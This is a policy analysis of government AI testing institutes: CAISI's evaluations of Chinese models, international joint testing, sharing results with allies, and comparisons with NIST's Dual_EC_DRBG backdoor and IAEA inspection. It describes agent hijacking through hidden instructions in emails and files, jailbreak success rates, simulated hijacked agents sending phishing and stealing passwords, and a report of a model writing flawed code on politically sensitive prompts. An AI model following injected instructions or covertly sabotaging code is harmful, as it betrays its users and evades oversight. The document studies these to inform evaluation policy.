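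Even if nobody steals a secret flaw, others may discover it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. If the yearly rate r stays the same, the chance that somebody else has found a particular flaw after n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At 5.7% a year, the chance is about 25% after five years. AI models now search for flaws much faster than people could in 2017, so the rate is probably higher. At an illustrative 50% a year, the chance would be 97% after five years. Weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards may be even harder to keep secret, because anyone with an account can look for them. An institute therefore has good reason to keep a jailbreak from the public for the weeks a repair takes, but much less reason to withhold it from the developer or keep it secret for years.

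### The random-number standard that NIST withdrew

NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has itself relied on the NSA. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict, and in 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the standard did not show how the NSA had chosen them.

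The generator starts each step with a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's x-coordinate. It also multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. This person can reconstruct the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

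The result reveals the next secret number, and therefore every later output. The generator drops about 16 bits of each output, but this leaves only around 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can check quickly. Without d, finding the next secret number is practically impossible.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possible back door in August 2007, 14 months after NIST published the standard. They could not show that anyone knew d. NIST left the generator in its standard for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 removed it from the draft of a revised standard. Outside experts who reviewed the affair said NIST should hire more cryptographers and be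 able to reject the NSA's advice.

The back door may have helped America's adversaries too. In 2012 intruders altered Juniper Networks' firewall software, which used the same generator, and replaced Q with a point of their own. This could have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not discover the tampering until 2015.

The comparison with AI testing is imperfect. NIST had to publish the generator because companies needed to build it into their products, whereas a test can work well even if few people have seen it. There is also no evidence that the NSA has rigged its AI benchmark. But honest testers make mistakes, and Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness only because they could read the standard. If the NSA's benchmark misses an important kind of attack, or its threshold is far too high, no outsider can notice.

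Publication alone did not make NIST act on the warning, so an institute also needs someone with the authority to demand an answer. A government that can't publish its benchmark could let outside experts with security clearances examine it and report to Congress. The five senators asked in August whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. Such experts might well catch a bad test, but they could say little publicly about what they found, so their work would do more to improve threat assessment than to reassure the public.

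## Assessing foreign models while claiming impartiality

CAISI's best-known public reports are about Chinese models, and it is unclear whether anyone in China has reason to believe them. An institute that assesses threats for its own government can look only at what worries that government, but one that verifies an agreement is useful only if the other side accepts its findings, including the unwelcome ones. According to NIST, the US centre's mission includes working with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards, which suits threat assessment much better than verification.

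An institute's measurements are biased if its scores are systematically wrong for one side, for example because testers ran a foreign model with poor settings. Even if every score is right, its selection is biased if somebody chose tests, comparisons or headlines that favour one side. Other testers can expose biased measurements by repeating the tests, but they won't expose biased selection this way, because a one-sided set of tests favours the same side each time.

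### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

In its first major report of this kind, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

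The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the gap was about one point, with Opus 4 at 90.2% and V3.1 at 89.0%, according to a table that CAISI published that December.

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

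The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. CAISI's summary gives only the ratio, which could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

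On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced these results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to MeriTalk, however, CAISI's testers called the results preliminary, acknowledged that their measurements had limitations, and said that including a model was not a claim that it was superior to any other.

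### Criticisms of the evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a "political hit piece". Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals and so has an interest in the matter, but several of the complaints deserve an answer. Nobody outside CAISI could reproduce its private benchmarks. CAISI tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias. It also warned about national security without clearly separating DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to China, from the downloadable model, which can run on a user's own computer without sending prompts anywhere.

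The complaint about the app is only partly right. A company that runs DeepSeek on its own servers keeps its data away from DeepSeek, and Hartford is right that CAISI reported no back door. But an agent can be hijacked wherever the model runs. Even on a company's own server, it can read a malicious email and send the company's passwords to whoever wrote it.

Keeping some benchmarks private stops developers from training on them, but a rival then has to take CAISI's word for the results.

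Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did compare it with gpt-oss, which is open, but the scores support a similar objection. In CAISI's December table, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking tests. American AI was ahead when each country's best model was compared, but a company looking for a free model to run on its own computers would have reached a different conclusion from the same scores. Lutnick's announcement was therefore selective, even if CAISI measured everything correctly.

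The choice of American models matters too. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language.

Researchers can test both countries' models for political bias. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises to respond to. DeepSeek's preferences were more hawkish than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o but similar to those of Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. On this test, a model's nationality was a poor predictor of its behaviour. CAISI's question about Communist Party narratives is reasonable for a threat assessment, but it can't show whether Chinese models are more politically biased than American ones.

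### Later evaluations and changes in method

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025. CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its public reports stopped in June 2026 but evidently resumed for Chinese models, since it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. Six days later, CAISI and the UK's institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

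| Published | Models | What the testers measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content | Worse than the American models in every area |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, political content | A modest improvement on V3.1, and heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind, but usually cheaper than a similar American model |
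| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | About six months behind, with mixed security |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Hacking | Well behind the best American models, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

CAISI's methods changed considerably between reports. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI kept the earlier capability benchmarks but enlarged its set of political questions, so the political scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The three 2026 reports include no political test.

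By May 2026 CAISI was also combining results into a single capability score, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

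DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop tests because V4 Pro did well on them, but that doesn't settle which tests should have been included. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Giving more weight to mathematics would have shortened the estimated lag.

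Whether the gap is growing is also disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's chart showed American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI's next report found a shorter lag, with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matching the overall capability of an American model released six months earlier and the hacking capability of one released four months earlier.

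Some of CAISI's later findings were favorable to Chinese companies. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but it later found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. For that model's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, which testers trying to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to do. It reported that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

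The comparison of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report still needs careful interpretation. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer protections on, including filters for dangerous content, but tested the Chinese models without any added protections. CAISI disclosed this difference, which reflects what customers get when they pay for the American product or host the Chinese model. But because the test compares a finished service with a bare model, it is weaker evidence of which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

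### What other testers found

AISI took part in the Kimi K3 test, which gives some outside support to CAISI's findings on hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

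This was a joint test by two allies, so it is weaker evidence than a separate British test would have been. Small differences between scores also mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one.

*Security Stress Test*, from the independent research group FAR.AI, found that simple attacks defeated V4 Pro's protections almost every time on DeepSeek's own service. This supports CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, though not its exact figures, which concerned older models.

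A Chinese government institute, CAICT, has also found risks in Chinese models. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated nine of them medium risk. But it anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so nobody can match them with CAISI's.

### What open weights allow

The weights of many leading Chinese models are public, so an institute can test them without the bargaining described earlier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai, the developer, could not refuse, take the model back or see the test questions. Researchers in any other country can test the same weights.

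Models are harder to assess without their weights. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had released the model but not yet its weights, and they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

Even with the weights, an institute can't test a model before its release or find out what the developer uses internally. It also can't assume that the developer's online service behaves the same way as the model it tested. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, and warned that results there might differ, especially for security. Developers could also stop releasing their weights. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers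 to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though open-source technology would be approved automatically.

Having all of a model's weights doesn't reveal everything it will do, either. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) describes a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's models tended to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Despite the title, the finding doesn't show intent, since the flaws could be a side effect of training. But a tester who used only ordinary coding tasks would have missed them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave.

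Weights are of limited use for verifying a cap on training. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The published model reveals N, which is about 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek says that D was 14.8 trillion, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over three times the limit in the MIRI treaty. If DeepSeek had actually used twice as much data, N would be the same, and an inspector with only the weights would have no direct way to tell.

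### What would persuade a rival

Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is an even chance that a Chinese model has a serious flaw, and an American institute then reports one. The official's new odds are

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if flawed) / P(report if sound)

If the official starts with even odds that a model is flawed and thinks the institute would report a flaw in 90% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones, a report of a flaw raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If the official thinks the institute would instead find a reason to condemn 60% of sound Chinese models, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The institute may have run the same test in both cases. Favourable findings like those on GLM-5.2 therefore help an institute that wants a rival to believe its accusations, because they show that it doesn't condemn every model.

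Publishing methods helps too, and CAISI now explains its settings and scoring in some detail. It could make its private tests more credible by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions before using them and releasing the questions once it retires the test. Anyone could then check that the questions hadn't changed. This would work for PortBench, which contains nothing obviously dangerous, but not for a test about pathogens.

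Replication is harder because a rival can repeat only half of each comparison. A laboratory in Beijing can download GLM-5.2 and run ExploitBench on it. But it can't repeat CAISI's tests of American models' hacking ability, because CAISI ran them with outer protections disabled, and the public versions have those protections switched on. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes' Kimi K3 report didn't name the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2%.

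CAISI gives American models the same tests, but since the halt it has published their scores mainly for comparison with Chinese models. A rival would have more reason to trust an institute that also published full reports on its own country's models and stated their flaws prominently.

It would also help to separate the tests from their consequences, because when a bad result can lose a Chinese company customers, the Chinese government has a reason to dispute even an accurate one. The Center for a New American Security has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. A Chinese editor's introduction to a translation of the proposal, in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), dismissed it as confrontational thinking that would serve to lobby for suppressing China. That reaction is predictable, but American proposals make it easier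 to defend. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) opposes a complete ban on Chinese models but calls for restrictions as well as tests. Brand and Lambert reported that the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement in October 2026.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test the safety of a later version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI published the results in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. American officials may still doubt an evaluation that DeepSeek paid for, just as Chinese officials doubt CAISI's. But if CAISI and Concordia AI ran an agreed set of tests on the same weights and got the same results, both governments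 would find those results much harder to dismiss.

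## Sharing results abroad and keeping a national lead

Governments that trust each other already run agreed tests on the same models, mainly through the Network, the international group of government testing institutes. They mostly exchange methods there. The known exchanges of results on unreleased models have been between Britain and the United States.

### The Network

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. Germany and Italy had also been candidates, but the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be the final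 member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

The founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), says that signatories may share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", but it does not require any member to share results with another.

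The United States was the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that Britain took over as coordinator. China has its own institute but is not a member.

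The United States' position in the Network is unclear. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed it as a member in July, after a meeting in Seoul. But the reports on the Network's second and third joint tests list no American participant. The US centre's most visible foreign partner is UK AISI, and the two tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together that same month.

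### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran their first joint test, using three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. NIST acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but the testers wanted to learn how to run a test together, and they met weekly to compare notes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the exercise a "proof-of-concept".

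The second, in 2025, tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore's institute led it and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and native speakers checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages, though within about 10–15% of the English results. In Malay, Telugu, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

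Some members took part without much control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Kenya did contribute ten of its own fraud tasks to the third exercise.

That third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents. In one half, also led by Singapore, agents faced tasks involving fraud or private data in nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, and some harmless tasks led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the better agent behaved acceptably on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. These rates were well below those in the earlier test of conversations, but that test used different models and tasks.

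Canada's team noticed that one agent did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on the private-data tasks, which an English-speaking institute would have missed. The agent apparently did better because it was worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expects such agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

AISI led the other half, in which Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks and varied one setting at a time. Removing a single tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt only one model's performance. Seah and colleagues identify that model as Model E in one passage and Model F in another. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. An institute that received only the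 scores could have mistaken some of those faults for a lack of hacking ability.

As far as the published accounts show, none of this involved sharing results on unreleased models. The models tested on hacking were openly released, and the one closed model among the agents was apparently already a product, since its developer had described its language abilities. The members were cautious even about public models. Vij and colleagues name the two they tested but don't say which score belongs to which, and Seah and colleagues name none.

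Britain and the United States went further together. Their institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, according to UK AISI, and that autumn they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST reported that they also tested OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before the model's release in December 2024.

### What gives away an advantage

An institute can share a great deal without giving away anything of strategic value. This table ranks what it might share from safest to riskiest.

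| What an institute shares | What the recipient could do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Understand other institutes' reports | Definitions of a pass and a fail in the third joint test |
| Software | Run tests sooner and more cheaply | Inspect, AISI's free testing toolkit |
| Test methods | Draw out more of a model's ability, for good or ill | The Network's first guide to best practice, July 2026 |
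| Test questions | Train a model to pass, or learn which dangerous tasks to try | Fraud and privacy tasks in the joint tests |
| Results on named models | Pick the best model to use or steal | The joint report on Kimi K3 |
| Vulnerabilities | Attack the model until its developer repairs it | AISI's reports to OpenAI, which went to the developer and not to another state |
| Access to the model | Use the model, and find its abilities and flaws independently | The UK–US agreement of April 2024 |

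Sharing software can keep a country involved in joint testing even when its testers do not take part. The hacking tasks in the third joint test ran on code the US centre had published.

Whether sharing results or keeping the national lead comes first can depend on what is being shared. The United States can share a result on a Chinese model without giving up any of its lead, but a result on an unreleased American model reveals what American companies will soon be able to sell. Access to a model through an online service that the developer can switch off gives away much less than a copy of its weights.

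In a paper that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but should withhold dangerous data sets and details of jailbreaks. The Network's own guide covers only the kind of information the institute would share, such as how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep usable logs. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) similarly recommends that members start with work that gains from collaboration, such as agreeing on standards.

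### Who must agree before AISI warns a third country

Suppose AISI finds, three weeks before an American model launches, that the model can take over power grid control systems. Germany uses the same systems, and AISI wants to warn the German institute. Whose permission does AISI need?

AISI would normally need the developer's consent to share results abroad, because companies usually lend unreleased models in confidence, and a confidentiality clause typically bars the borrower from passing on what it learns. The exact terms are hard to check. In 2024 NIST declined to release its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Executive Order 14409 also attaches nondisclosure requirements to the access developers give the US government. English courts can excuse a breach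 of confidence that serves the public interest, but they can't make the developer lend AISI its next model.

Whether AISI also needs an American agency's permission depends on where the finding came from. Intelligence services follow a rule called originator control, under which whoever supplies a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. If AISI found the danger on its own, using its own test, Britain is the originator and does not need American permission under this rule. If the National Security Agency supplied the test, or the tip that led AISI to look, the agency can refuse permission. If AISI and the US centre ran the test together, each would expect the other to ask before sharing the finding.

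British governments take this rule seriously. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the Foreign Office to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had argued that publication would lead the United States to share less intelligence. The court ruled against him largely because an American judge had already made the substance public. Parliament restricted such orders three years later. Given how hard ministers fought over seven paragraphs of old information, the government is unlikely to let AISI pass on a new American secret without asking the United States first.

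Britain's own security agencies may also have to agree before the institute shares a warning abroad. An AI test involving attacks on power grids could draw on what GCHQ knows about such attacks, so GCHQ would want to check that the warning didn't reveal that knowledge.

Getting consent from every party may be hard even when each consent is easy to get. If the developer, an American agency and a British one each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing within a week, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51%.

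AISI could avoid some of this by sending less detail. Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report that leaves out the source so that more people may read it. Similarly, AISI could tell the German government which control systems to repair without naming the model or explaining the attack. The Germans might still guess whose model it was, but they could start the repairs. Ideally, AISI would settle these permissions when it signs an access agreement, because a developer has less reason to refuse before there is a damaging finding to hide.

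### Mythos and the agreements with allies

Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with Britain and the United States in the Five Eyes alliance, but they got access to Mythos only in the first week of June, according to a comment by Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS. For about seven weeks after AISI's warning in April, they knew that the model could find weaknesses in their systems but couldn't use it to look for them.

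Anthropic had already signed a memorandum with the Australian government on 31 March that included a promise to share findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute (Anthropic, 2026). That promise evidently did not give Australia early access to the model itself.

AISI's report won Britain some admirers. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

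The agreements that followed cover much less than the one with Washington. Under a memorandum of 25 May, the British and Australian institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, collaborate on research and consider exchanging staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Neither that announcement nor the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) mentions access to models. The Australian institute was still being set up, so it could have done little with such access.

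Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to found an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Three weeks later, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement (reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry and Commerce in *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). The two countries promised to share best practice and exchange expertise, but the statement again does not mention access.

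The German statement also raises a problem that the Australian one doesn't, because it acknowledges the powers of the EU AI Office, which can fine developers. A company that trusts AISI because AISI can't punish it may object to AISI sharing its findings with Germany, in case they reach the Office. AISI could forbid Germany to pass them on, but German officials would then hold evidence of a danger that the Office has a legal duty to deal with.

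### Holding back or sharing

Sharing a secret with more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of the other nine members of the Network had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. A leak about an unrepaired flaw could help criminals, and AISI would lose the trust of the developer and of Washington. This risk is a good reason to tell Germany before telling everyone, but it doesn't justify keeping the flaw from every country, since a country can't protect its grid from an attack it doesn't know about.

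Protecting a national lead is a weaker reason to withhold test results than it seems. America's lead in AI rests on chips, engineers, training methods and weights, and sharing a finding that a model can attack power grids gives none of these away. A rival would learn from the finding that such an ability is possible and so worth pursuing, but developers usually advertise their models' abilities at launch, so withholding the finding often keeps the secret for only a few weeks. Those weeks matter more if an intelligence agency hopes to use the ability before others prepare for it. The agency's interest is then directly opposed to that of the ally AISI wants to warn.

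Some members also have their own developers. A French official who learns about the weaknesses of an American model might be tempted to tell Mistral, a French competitor. Confidentiality rules can reduce this risk, and AISI could withhold commercial details that are irrelevant to safety.

The main argument for sharing results is that the danger crosses borders. Once a model is on sale, someone in any country can use it to attack a hospital in another. Britain also benefits when Germany's grid is secure, because European countries trade electricity and their companies depend on each other.

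Sharing also saves money. Suppose a thorough test costs £1 million. If ten institutes each test a model, they spend £10 million. If two test it and send their results to the other eight, the total is £2 million, and the second team can still catch the first one's mistakes. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, adds that developers could otherwise face national tests with conflicting standards. But the saving depends on the other eight institutes trusting the two that test, and an institute that never tests anything will gradually lose the ability to judge other people's results.

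Verifying a treaty would require sharing information even with rivals. But under a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors would mostly share records of chips and computation, so a government could agree to this and still keep the riskiest items in the table to itself. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA he could even imagine warning China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. Such a warning would need to include very little detail about how the model could help.

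### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. The prime minister wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
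- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, though Barker notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) that the timetable could shift.

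The proposal would include China, which the Network leaves out. It calls for developers to inform governments but doesn't specify whether a government that learns of a danger must tell the others. That omission probably makes agreement easier, but it leaves the German grid in the example no safer. Burnham's offer has a similar limit, because AISI can lend its staff and methods to anyone but not an American company's model.

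*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain presents itself as an honest broker. Chinese officials may find this hard to accept, because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and its institute depends on American developers. The institute has also just published a test of a Chinese model jointly with its American counterpart. Chinese officials have less reason to object to Britain's draft standards, which they can read and criticise without trusting whoever wrote them.

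### The International Atomic Energy Agency

People who want an international body to verify limits on AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and they have had to solve several of the problems an AI inspectorate would face.

The first is secrecy. Under its standard inspection agreement from the early 1970s, the agency may ask only for the information it needs and may not pass what it learns to other states, except that its 35-state board of governors can receive the specific facts it needs to judge whether a state has complied. A state can keep its most sensitive designs at home and let inspectors read them there. A 1997 protocol gave inspectors access to more places but also lets states protect commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment.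 These rules protect secrets much more than the MIRI draft's rule of telling Washington and Beijing everything, and a developer would probably prefer them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses intelligence from its members, with mixed results. In 1992 its analysis of samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of its plutonium. In February 1993 the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs were persuasive partly because the agency had found the discrepancy itself.

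In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that documents the United States had given it about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. An AI inspectorate would need the same freedom to reject evidence from its most powerful member.

Originator control has also caused trouble there. In 2008 the agency wanted Iran to respond to documents describing suspected weapons research, but the states that had supplied some of them would not let it give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. An accused developer or government would have a similar complaint if an inspector said that secret evidence proved its model dangerous.

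The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it, as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did. But the IAEA's promotion is part of a bargain in which states that give up nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with reactors, medicine and farming. Separate departments do the two jobs. Even so, in 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the agency had given about $55 million in technical help over a decade to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the US listed as sponsors of terrorism. The Manchester Compact could copy the bargain by offering AISI's help with testing to countries that accept checks. Offering help with testing is much less dangerous than offering frontier models.

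The comparison with nuclear inspection fails in several places. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough that someone could make a bomb. AI has no equivalent measure. The closest is the amount of computation used in training, but the amount needed to produce a dangerous model falls as training methods improve. The agency aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights in hours and leave the original in place. Testers who get a model to show a dangerous ability may also learn how to build a weapon, which inspectors don't learn from counting fuel rods.

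Nuclear and AI inspections also differ politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from full inspections, so the most powerful countries could support the treaty without being fully inspected themselves. Most of the leading AI developers are in two of those states, the United States and China, so a treaty on AI would have to start by inspecting those two countries.

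## Reassuring the public under political control

Citizens also have to decide whether to believe their own government's testing institute, and most can't repeat its tests. They face much the same problem as a Chinese official reading an American report, except that the politicians in charge of the institute want their votes.

Reassurance can follow from evidence, as when an institute finds that a model's safeguards hold and publishes the result, but would also have published a failure. Reassurance can also be an aim set before the results arrive, and it then affects which results the institute publishes, how it words them and what it leaves out. The press release can be the same in both cases, because they differ only in what the institute would have published after a bad test, and the public rarely sees that.

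Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. A candid institute misses two of them, so it gives the all-clear to those two and to the 80 safe models. A model it clears has a 2 in 82 chance of being dangerous, or about 2%. An institute that wants to keep people calm clears 12 of the dangerous models along with the safe ones, which raises the chance to 12 in 92, or about 13%. If it clears every model, the chance is 20%, the same as without any testing.

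Exaggeration also makes warnings less credible. People have little reason to heed an institute that warns about many safe models as well as dangerous ones, just as a rival government has little reason to believe an institute that condemns most of its sound models.

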